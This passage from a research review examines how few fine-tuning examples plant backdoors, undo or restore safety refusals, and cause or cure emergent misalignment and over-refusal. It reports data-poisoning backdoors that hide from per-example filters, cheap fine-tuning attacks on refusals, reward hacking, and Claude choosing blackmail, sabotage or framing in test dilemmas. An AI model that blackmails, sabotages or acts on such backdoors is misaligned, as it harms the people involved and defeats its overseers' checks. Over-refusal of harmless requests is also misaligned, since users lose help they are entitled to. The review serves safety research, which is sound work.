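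Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, the Spanish words add little to the loss, so training does little to make Spanish more likely in general. This resembles blocking, with the instruction corresponding to the tone the rat already knows. In an experiment that fits this comparison, they first taught a model that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish. An instruction that relied on this association then worked as an inoculation, but it had no such effect on a model that hadn't learned the association.

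If this explanation is right, instructions that produce more of the behaviour before training should do more to prevent the model from learning it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four of the five cases it tested. In the fifth, no instruction produced any reward hacking before training, yet some still prevented the model from learning it. Wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective against flattery than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to misbehave often failed to produce the bad behaviour, perhaps because the models rejected harmful requests.

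An inoculation prompt marks the bad examples just as a trigger does. The grading prompt in Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment was an inoculation prompt. Clean examples without the prompt can help confine the behaviour to prompts that include it. In the financial-advice experiment, the inoculation prompt alone did not reduce misalignment on ordinary prompts at the higher of two learning rates, but it did once the researchers added clean instructions. But in the reward-hacking experiment, matching clean examples made the model worse whenever the inoculation prompt was present. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that prompts that merely resemble the inoculation prompt can also bring out misbehaviour.

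In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) use different prompts for examples with and without an unwanted trait, a method they call stratified inoculation prompting. They assume that most training examples show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as technical vocabulary and reckless financial advice, and that the developer can identify a few that show only the wanted one. The developer adds the inoculation prompt to the reckless examples and a variety of prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour to the clean ones. The developer also repeats the clean examples until they make up a quarter of training.

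The table gives average scores, from 0 to 100, for the unwanted trait under an ordinary assistant prompt. In the three middle columns, 5 per cent of the distinct examples were clean.

| Unwanted trait | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Inoculation | Stratified inoculation | All examples clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 27.8 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| Capital letters | 4.9 | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
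| Poetic style | 7.1 | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 19.6 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 16.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Harmful financial advice | 8.0 | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 22.9 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 18.1 |

Repeating the clean examples accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers repeated them just as often but gave every example the inoculation prompt, the unwanted traits were stronger on average and the wanted ones weaker. Repetition partly made up for a lack of distinct clean examples. On average, repeating the 5 per cent worked about as well as having 25 or 50 per cent distinct clean examples without repeats.

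Putting bad examples in the clean group by mistake noticeably increased the unwanted trait, while mistakenly giving clean examples the inoculation prompt did little harm and could even help. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced the unwanted trait under that prompt roughly in proportion. These clean answers counteract the behaviour directly because they appear with its trigger.

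### Checking training examples one at a time

Developers commonly screen training data with a classifier or judge model that inspects each example. In the German experiment, a search for German text would find nothing in the planted lists, because they contain only numbers. A more cautious developer might fine-tune a trial model on all the lists from one source and test it. A trial with the 5,000 planted lists would show no German, and neither would a trial with the clean lists. Both sources would pass, but a model trained on both would answer Michael in German 72 per cent of the time.

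A better trial would mix the suspect examples with others of the same task and format, then test the model on prompts containing whatever distinguishes the suspect source, such as a name, a template or a tag. Testing every combination of sources quickly becomes impractical, as 20 sources can form more than a million combinations. Testing only the final mixture takes fewer tests, but the planted behaviour will not show up if the test prompts lack the trigger.

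Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising the features that identify a source before mixing the data. They haven't tested this as a defence, but the German backdoor disappeared when they removed the names, which suggests that it could work. Removing these features is harder when the subject identifies the source. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models, and if only the medical one has an unwanted trait, medicine could become the trigger. A developer can't remove medicine from medical examples, so the trials would need to include medical questions.

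These experiments show that an example's effect can depend on the other examples in the training set, so a filter that scores each example separately can't guarantee that the whole set is safe. The experiments used two small language models, nearly always trained with LoRA. Because the researchers constructed the data, the results don't show how often such combinations occur by accident.

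## How few examples undo safety training, and how few restore it?

Most of the planted behaviours discussed so far were new to the models, but developers train models to refuse harmful requests before release. Fine-tuning on ten examples can be enough to undo these refusals, and fine-tuning on a single example, used ten times, can restore them. This suggests that more examples don't always make a behaviour firmer.

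### A hundred harmful examples

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT models on ten harmful examples. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that five passes over those examples compromised the model's safety training and cost less than $0.20.

In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues used between 10 and 1,000 harmful examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only harmless ones in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Both groups tested models on HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, and had a judge model decide which answers were unsafe. The table shows the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning. A dash means the researchers don't give the number of passes with the result.

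| Fine-tuning data | Distinct examples | Passes | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | – | 1.5 → 95.5 | 12.1 → 98.8 |
| Harmful | 1,000 | – | 1.5 → 99.4 | 12.1 → 100.0 |
| Harmless, all weights trained | 100 | 5 | 6.2 → 75.4 | 7.3 → 63.6 |
| Harmless, all weights trained | 5,000 | 5 | 6.2 → 71.2 | 7.3 → 57.9 |
| Harmless, LoRA | 100 | 5 | 6.2 → 2.4 | 7.3 → 4.5 |
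| Harmless, LoRA | 5,000 | 5 | 6.2 → 44.8 | 7.3 → 9.1 |

The two studies give different starting rates for the same models, probably because they used different judges, so small differences between their results mean little. A hundred harmful examples also raised GPT-4.1's rate from 0 to 96.4 per cent. Using 1,000 examples instead of 100 added only a few points, but the rate was already close to its maximum, so this comparison can't show whether the larger set did deeper damage.

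Mixing the 100 harmful examples with ordinary task data didn't protect the models. Llama's rate was between 93.6 and 99.1 per cent when the rest of the training set was database queries, mathematics problems or conversation summaries. This fits the earlier finding that unrelated clean data barely weaken a planted behaviour.

### Losing refusals to harmless data

The harmless data in the table came from Alpaca and contained no harmful requests or refusals. After only 25 updates, from five passes through a hundred examples in batches of 20, Llama gave unsafe answers to three quarters of the harmful requests. A hundred examples from Dolly, another set of general instructions, had a similar effect, with unsafe answer rates of 66.9 per cent for Llama and 73.6 per cent for Qwen. Harmless examples can still affect safety because each one shows the model doing what the user asked.

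Some of this was general damage. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples and to 28.0 per cent after 5,000, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A developer who saw this would probably lower the learning rate and start again. Guo and colleagues argue that safety suffers far more than other abilities, and Qwen is better evidence for this than Llama. Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than five points after 100 examples, while its attack success rate rose by 56 points.

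LoRA seems to prevent the collapse at 100 examples, though less so at 5,000. Part of this apparent protection may come from a learning rate that was low for LoRA. The LoRA runs used four times the rate of full fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. In the excerpted results of *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics problems still weakened safety substantially in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did.

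Extra safety training gave little protection against later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues first trained some models on 256 additional safety examples and others on about 10,000, for five passes each, which brought the attack success rate to zero. They then fine-tuned all weights on the same 100 harmless examples. Llama's rate rose to 85.7 per cent with the smaller safety set and 59.6 per cent with the larger one, and Qwen's to 72.4 and 67.5 per cent. Training on the larger safety set took about 2,500 updates, and 25 updates on harmless data undid most of its effect. Llama with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than Llama with none.

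To check whether a few unusual examples did the damage, the researchers used two published methods to select 100 Alpaca examples that should conflict least with safety training, judging by the direction in which each example would move the weights. Fine-tuning on these examples still raised the attack success rate in Llama to between 53 and 71 per cent, compared with 63 to 83 per cent for random examples. Selecting examples this way usually reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

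The kind of task seems to matter more. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on task data without harmful examples, its rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 7.6 per cent for mathematics, 18.5 per cent for database queries and 30.9 per cent for summaries. These collections hold thousands of examples, yet they did less harm than 100 general instructions in the other study. The comparison is loose because the training settings differed, but the number of harmless examples is a poor guide to the risk.

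Extra passes over the data don't necessarily make a model less safe, either. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single pass over harmless data undid most of the safety training in some small Gemma and Llama models. Three passes often gave about the same result on English tests. In some tests in other languages, longer training lowered the rate of harmful answers, perhaps because the models became less able to answer at all. This loss of ability might also explain why Llama's rate in the table is slightly lower after 5,000 harmless examples than after 100.

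Refusal rates can also miss part of the change. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini could give more toxic answers after fine-tuning on harmless data, including threats and insults that the original model hadn't produced. The researchers measured toxicity only in answers to questions the model didn't refuse.

### One example, ten times

Zhang and colleagues repaired their damaged models with a single question and answer. The question is how to bypass security checks, and the answer is a refusal in two short sentences. They trained on this pair for ten epochs. With only one example, each epoch is one update, so "one shot" here means one distinct example and ten updates.

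| Model | Harmful examples used earlier | Original rate (%) | After damage (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 1.5 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 23.6 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 10.6 |

The repair lowered every model's attack success rate to slightly below its original level. Mistral and Qwen still gave harmful answers to at least one request in ten, because they had never refused every harmful request. GPT-4.1's rate returned from 96.4 per cent to zero with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts. In tests on Llama-2, the repair took no more than ten epochs whether the model had 7 billion or 70 billion parameters, and whether the researchers had damaged it with 10 or 1,000 harmful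 examples.

A repaired model that refuses more than the original might also refuse harmless requests. Scores on general tests barely changed, so the repaired models don't refuse everything, but such tests contain few harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a frozen program. Adding more safety examples made the models only slightly safer and worse at their tasks, so over-refusal deserves a direct test.

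To find the single example, the researchers used an algorithm to search 256 candidates for the one that would best bring the model's answers to harmful requests back towards the original model's, while leaving its answers to ordinary tasks unchanged. This search needs both harmful requests and task data. But the exact choice doesn't seem critical, since examples chosen from three other safety collections worked about as well, including one in which the user says "Tell me something bad" and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question.

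Other choices of safe answers gave only a partial repair. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 95.2 per cent. Training on safe answers about a single topic lowered it to between 0.6 and 16.4 per cent, so it matters which safe answers a developer chooses.

The repair even worked on a backdoor. After fine-tuning, Llama complied with 92.7 per cent of harmful requests that contained a trigger. After ten updates on the refusal, which didn't include the trigger, it complied with none. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that clean examples without the trigger do little against a backdoor, but timing may explain the difference. In those earlier experiments, the model trained on clean and planted examples in the same run, so the planted examples kept renewing the behaviour. Here Llama trained on the refusal afterwards, without any more planted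 examples.

Damage from harmless data also takes few examples to repair. Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to return the attack success rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples after fine-tuning on 5,000. Longer fine-tuning may therefore leave more to repair even when the attack success rate is no higher, though they don't report whether fewer than 50 would have worked.

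### Two hundred samples against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment was about as easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. Their summary table lists 200 samples as the number needed. In the text they report 35 updates in batches of four, which they count as 120 samples, although 35 × 4 is 140. Even 200 is a thirtieth of the number of insecure examples. After the secure-code training, the model's misalignment score was 0.1 per cent, which came from one ambiguous answer.

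Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, left only 0.5 per cent after the same 35 updates. But the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice apparently did more to stop the broad misbehaviour than to stop the narrow habit that had produced it. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 updates.

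The ratio of 6,000 to 200 overstates how much easier repair is, because 6,000 was the size of the whole training set and fewer examples can misalign a model. Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek model became detectably misaligned after somewhat more than 1,000 examples of insecure code. The repair results also cover only the models' behaviour immediately afterwards, and a behaviour that has stopped appearing may not have been removed.

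### Choosing between behaviours the model already has

Numbers this small make sense if fine-tuning mostly selects among behaviours that a model learned earlier. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant, LIMA, with only 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a version of this hypothesis for safety, in which small changes to the direction of a model's decisions account for the gains from safety training.

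Under this hypothesis, a few examples are enough because choosing between behaviors takes little information. If a model can already both refuse and comply, an example only has to show which to do, and a choice between two options takes one bit. If the model had never encountered a refusal, the examples would also have to show what a refusal is and when to refuse.

"Knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague, however, and critics have used them to reach the opposite conclusion. Raghavendra and colleagues and Nathan Lambert found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which they took as evidence that the hypothesis is incomplete. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a quantity that researchers can estimate:

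C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program can contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt. The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it. Including the target score δ answers part of the criticism, because a model can reach a good score with little information and still need much more for the last few points.

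Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs, which give an upper limit on that length. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2 per cent on school mathematics problems. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much larger ones added little. The smaller SmolLM3 model, after pretraining alone, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score on the same problems.

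The same experiments also tested untrained models. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 never scored above 1.1 per cent on the mathematics problems, whatever program the researchers tried, compared with 67.6 per cent after pretraining. The hypothesis predicts this result for a capability that a model has never acquired, but the test is extreme because the random model also lacked language. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so applying the results to refusals is an inference.

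Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree whether or not the starting version had learned to refuse harmful requests, so fine-tuning can't have caused the misalignment simply by removing safety training. Reasoning models also became misaligned through reinforcement learning. Their only training signal was a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a full example answer. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

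### The first words of a refusal

Another explanation is that refusal depends largely on how an answer begins. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* cites evidence that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens. We can write the probability of a complete refusal as

P(refusal) = P(refusing opening) × P(rest of the refusal | opening)

Suppose both factors are 0.99, so the model refuses 98 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning lowers only the first factor to 0.01, the model refuses about 1 per cent of the time, although it can finish a refusal as well as before. Training only has to make a few opening words likely again to repair this. A refusal example is especially effective because nearly all of its loss comes from those unlikely words.

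Guo and colleagues tested this by starting the damaged model's answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and letting it continue, without changing any weights. The attack success rate fell from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the version of Llama with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version with 10,000. The larger safety set had done little to preserve the model's tendency to begin a refusal, but it may have made the model much more likely to continue one it had begun.

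The researchers interpret this recovery as a sign that the model still knew what was harmful. But "I'm sorry" often introduces a refusal in ordinary text too, so a model might go on to refuse without having recognised the request as harmful. Even after the apology, the model with 256 extra examples gave unsafe answers to a third of the requests, so the opening alone doesn't determine whether an answer is safe.

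Limiting changes to the first tokens of an answer during fine-tuning also helps preserve safety training. Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on Llama-2 fine-tuned on database queries. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's attack success rate from 0 to 15.4 per cent, while a method by Qi and colleagues that limits these changes kept it to 3.3 per cent.

A model can continue an opening only with text it is able to produce. If it has never learned a subject, this explanation predicts that losing its refusals will make it attempt an answer, but not that the answer will be correct.

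### A change in few directions

The third explanation is that a refusal changes the weights mainly in a few directions. A weight matrix in a large model can change in thousands of independent directions, but when Zhang and colleagues calculated how one refusal would change each matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 directions accounted for 92 per cent of the change, measured by squared size. Changing the damaged models along only 20 directions was enough to restore their refusals. The models remained unsafe if the change was too small, and also refused harmless requests if it was too large.

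Part of this result is arithmetic. In one update, each token in a text changes a weight matrix in a single direction, and these changes are added together. A short text can therefore move the matrix in at most as many directions as it has tokens, whatever its subject. Different refusals also produced similar changes, which is more informative. In the three newer open models, the main directions for one general refusal overlapped with those for the average of the whole safety set by 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 would be complete overlap. This would explain why one refusal can replace many, although the overlap may partly reflect the wording that refusals tend to share.

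Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's refusals and its answers to science questions were to changes in the weights. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49 per cent of the sensitivity across the 64 leading directions for refusals, and 27 per cent for science answers. Sensitivity was therefore more concentrated for refusals, but about half of it still lay in the other 63 directions.

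They also located the damage in the last layers of the model. After harmless fine-tuning, signs of a coming refusal still built up through the layers, but signs of compliance became stronger. Copying the undamaged model's internal state at the final layer into the damaged model restored 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusing. But the final layer's state almost entirely determines the next word, so copying it would restore most of the original preference wherever the damage had occurred. The surviving signs of refusal in earlier layers are better evidence that fine-tuning had outweighed the refusal instead of deleting it.

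The small number of directions may also explain why repair is so fast. Under some assumptions about the shape of the loss, Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed grows no faster than

r × (ℓ ÷ μ) × ln(starting excess loss ÷ target excess loss)

Here r is the effective number of directions, ℓ measures how sharply the loss can curve, and μ measures how quickly it rises away from its minimum. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, and because of the logarithm, ten times as much excess loss adds only a fixed number of updates. This fits the similar repair times for models that differ in size and amount of damage. But the proof only covers how fast a model learns the repair example itself. It doesn't show that the model will then refuse other requests, which depends on how much the different refusals have in common.

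Wang and colleagues found ten features inside GPT-4o that contribute to emergent misalignment. A toxic-character feature had the strongest effect, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better. Many of the other nine related to sarcasm or fiction, and different bad datasets activated different combinations, so it is a simplification to describe emergent misalignment as a single direction. The tool used to find these features was trained on the model's activations on pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning amplified characters the model had already learned. Teaching a behaviour with no existing feature to amplify should therefore take many more examples.

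### Behaviours the model never learned

If any of the three explanations is right, a few examples should be able to release something a model has already learned, but not supply something it hasn't. Researchers can test this by removing a subject from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the text they used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, over as many as 10,000 updates. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. According to the researchers, several hundred updates or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards of that kind.

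The contrast was even clearer with fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly weakened the added safeguards, much as harmless instructions weaken refusals. It didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject. Harmless data can bring back knowledge that a safeguard has hidden, but it doesn't contain the missing facts. The filtered models could still use those facts when the researchers put them in the prompt, so filtering had removed the information but not the ability to use it.

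Other studies found filtered models much easier to teach. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the pretraining text, for a model with about 1 billion parameters. The model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. At 500 tokens each, that is around 200 texts, no more than some of the counts for refusals. A filtered model that was also trained against predicting medical text throughout pretraining needed about 2.09 million tokens.

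Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study measured. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning the facts that an exam would test. O'Brien and colleagues tested facts, while Glarou and Jaggi set their threshold by the loss on medical text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also used the loss. It found that removing whole documents had only a modest advantage over an unlearning method applied after pretraining, with its largest model needing 1.5 times as many tokens to recover. Removing individual medical words and phrases instead raised the figure to 13 times. Removing whole documents leaves medical passages in the rest of the text, so a model trained on that text may still learn some medicine.

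Filtering works less well against behaviours that don't depend on precise knowledge. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, filtered harmful text and added examples of refusals and moral education during pretraining, which reduced attack success from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues later fine-tuned several of these models to undo their safety, and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to change than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning particular facts, which only a small part of the training text contains, but can't prevent a tendency such as attempting to comply with harmful requests. A model learns to comply from any text in which someone does what they are asked.

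## Do safe answers to the risky request itself teach more than safe behaviour in general?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's refusals, so developers often mix in some safety examples. They can add good answers of any kind, hoping that a model used to behaving well will continue to do so, or safe answers to the specific requests that might otherwise get harmful ones.

The dispute about child language suggests a way to frame this choice. If entrenchment is right, any well-behaved answer would make bad ones less likely, just as every use of "laugh" is supposed to count against "Mom laughed the baby". If pre-emption is right, a safe answer would count only where a bad one was to be expected, so refusing to write a phishing email would count but giving a good soup recipe wouldn't. This analogy is the report's own, and nobody has tested it as a theory of safety training. It is also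 loose, because "made the baby laugh" expresses what "laughed the baby" is meant to say, while a refusal doesn't provide what a harmful answer would. Even for verbs, the evidence that models learn from competing forms is mixed.

The broadest version of the entrenchment prediction, in which any good answer counts, is already wrong, because the hundred Alpaca examples that undid most of Llama's refusals were all harmless and helpful. A narrower version might still hold, in which good answers count if they share the subject or wording of the risky request. Pre-emption can't require an exact match, since one refusal about bypassing security checks, repeated ten times, restored refusals of many other requests.

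### Refusals spread across kinds of harm

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which safety examples work best. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a small selection from a set of 2,483 safety examples. A classifier sorted the safety examples into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. When the researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

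Refusals of harmful requests worked better as safety examples than either refusals of harmless requests or safe answers to harmful ones. Taken at face value, this means that both the request and the answer matter. But the labels are imprecise. One example labelled as a refusal of a harmless request answers a question about robbery laws in Kentucky by saying that robbery is a serious crime. Fifty examples also have little effect. On a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm), 50 random safety examples lowered the model's average score only from 2.37 to 2.16.

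For larger selections, the researchers' main method has four steps:

1. A language model labels each safety example with one or more categories of harm.
2. The classifier removes everything except refusals of harmful requests.
3. The researchers draw the same number of refusals at random from each category.
4. They mix these with the 20,000 ordinary examples and fine-tune the model.

The table compares harm scores for this method, random choice, and a version that balances the categories but keeps all four types of example. The score was 2.37 without safety examples.

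| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced, all types | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With 150 examples, the balanced refusals cut the harm score by half, while random examples cut it by 38 per cent. On a separate test with attack prompts, the model gave unsafe answers to 20.4 per cent of the prompts with the balanced refusals and 27.4 per cent with random examples. The advantage is modest. By interpolation, about 115 balanced refusals did as much as 150 random examples, and at 500 examples the methods hardly differed.

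The abstract reports a larger benefit, a 41 per cent reduction in harm from 0.05 per cent additional data. The reduction matches the result for 100 refusals chosen by a related method, but 100 is 0.5 per cent of 20,000, not 0.05 per cent. That method also did slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100, so a single good result from it is weak evidence.

Comparing the last two columns comes closest to isolating the value of refusing the risky request. But removing the other types changes the requests and the answers at the same time, and the uncertainty ranges overlap at both 100 and 150 examples.

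### Requests the model would have answered

The pre-emption prediction depends on what the model would otherwise have said. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *DataRx*. They gave three models harmful requests from Aegis, a public safety dataset, and separated the requests each model already refused from those it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned the models on one group or the other. Fine-tuning was consistently more protective when it used the requests a model had answered unsafely.

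Since the answers were identical, the difference must come from the requests. Pre-emption predicts this, but so does ordinary training, because a refusal the model would have given anyway hardly changes the weights. The two groups of requests may also have differed in subject or wording.

*DataRx* turns this idea into a selection method:

1. The researchers take 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 harmful answers, and record the model's internal state at the end of each. They average the states within each group, layer by layer, to get a refusal centre and a compliance centre.
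2. They give any pair of request and answer a refusal score: its similarity to the refusal centre minus its similarity to the compliance centre, averaged over the layers.
3. For each candidate safety example, they have the model write its own answer to the request and score both that answer and the safe one.
4. They subtract the score of the model's own answer from that of the safe answer and select the refusals with the largest differences.

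For a request about defacing Mount Rushmore, the safe answer in the dataset scored 0.140 and the model's own answer scored −0.100, a difference of 0.240. For a request about robbing the Louvre, the safe answer scored 0.148 and the model's own refusal scored 0.172. The difference was −0.024, so this example ranked near the bottom.

The researchers added one safety example per hundred task examples, or about 70 to 100 in all, and fine-tuned each model separately on seven tasks. The table gives the average attack success rate across the tasks, in per cent. "Balanced refusals" is Pham and colleagues' method.

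| Safety data | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, *DataRx* | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, *DataRx* | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |

The abstract emphasises the fall in Llama's rate from 59.2 to 13.7 per cent, which exaggerates the benefit because random examples from BeaverTails, another public dataset, left the model much less safe than no safety data at all. Some of the dataset's supposedly safe answers are unsafe. For example, one starts to explain how to slip an insect into someone's food. Much of the improvement therefore comes from avoiding bad examples. Compared with no safety data, *DataRx* lowered Llama's rate from 20.2 to 13.7 per cent. With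 the cleaner Aegis data, its advantage over balanced refusals was only one to three points.

Zhang and colleagues selected 100 examples by the refusal score of the safe answer alone, then 100 by the difference between that score and the score of the model's own answer. Selecting by the difference gave a lower attack success rate in all six combinations of model and dataset, for example 0.7 instead of 3.4 per cent for Llama with Aegis. This supports the idea that a refusal teaches more where the model would have gone wrong. *DataRx* doesn't compare refusals with good behaviour in general, because it considers only refusals of harmful requests.

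### When matching the situation isn't enough

The strongest evidence against relying on training examples that closely match the risky request comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. After they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. This suggests that showing a safe answer in place of the expected bad one is not enough.

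Training on answers that also explained the assistant's ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and increasing this data from roughly 30 to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1 per cent. The researchers matched that result with only 3 million tokens of quite different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This model also behaved better on a broader set of tests.

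That still doesn't make the case for entrenchment, because not all good advice worked. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its character. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

The matching dilemmas may also have produced a weak result because the model already tended to give similar answers. The researchers generated the transcripts with the model itself and kept those in which it behaved well. Since it already did so 78 per cent of the time, most of the examples probably resembled the requests in *DataRx* that a model already refused. Answers with better reasoning would have differed more from what the model would have said anyway. To separate the effect of matching dilemmas from the effect of unfamiliar answers, researchers would have to train one model on reasoned answers to the matching dilemmas and another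 on equally unfamiliar reasoned answers to unrelated dilemmas, with the same number of tokens.

### Refusals that spread too far

Models can overgeneralise refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked this during training on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. As the models refused more harmful requests, they also refused more harmless requests that sounded harmful. Two of the three models came to respond safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but they also refused over 20 per cent of these harmless requests.

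Lu and colleagues explain this with an approximation for how an update on one request x changes the answer to another request x′:

change in probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly the model's responses to two requests depend on its weights. It stayed high between harmful requests and their lookalikes throughout training, so training on a refusal of one also made the model more likely to refuse the other.

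The wording of refusals strongly affects how far they spread to harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the risky requests the same and varied only the answers. Some answers were stock refusals such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", some only explained why the request was harmful, and some did both. The table shows the percentage of harmless but risky-looking requests from the XSTest test that Llama-3.1-8B did not fully answer after training.

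| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Refusal and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52 | 61 | 29 |
| 512 | 68 | 63 | 25 |
| 1,024 | 76 | 64 | 29 |
| 2,048 | 84 | 65 | 30 |

In all these runs, the model complied with at most 6 per cent of plainly harmful requests. The additional stock refusals therefore added almost no safety but made the model refuse most of the harmless requests. Training on reasons alone hardly changed over-refusal. The contrast was weaker in other models. In Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal rose from 35 to 46 per cent after training on reasons, though with stock refusals it rose from 69 to 80 per cent.

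Type frequency may help to explain the difference. Children learn to extend a pattern to new cases by hearing it with many different words, and a stock refusal similarly pairs one sentence with hundreds of different requests. An explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal fits only a few requests. Consistent with this, reasons that named the requested action worked better than generic ones. With 256 examples, Llama fully answered 80 per cent of the lookalikes after training on specific reasons and 66 per cent with generic ones.

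Even an opening with no refusal in it had a similar effect. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every set of reasons, the share of lookalikes that Llama fully answered fell from 71 to 44 per cent. Varying the stock refusals helped only partly. The share rose from 39 to 55 per cent when 15 versions replaced the original wording and the reasons stayed the same.

### Helpful answers to requests that only look risky

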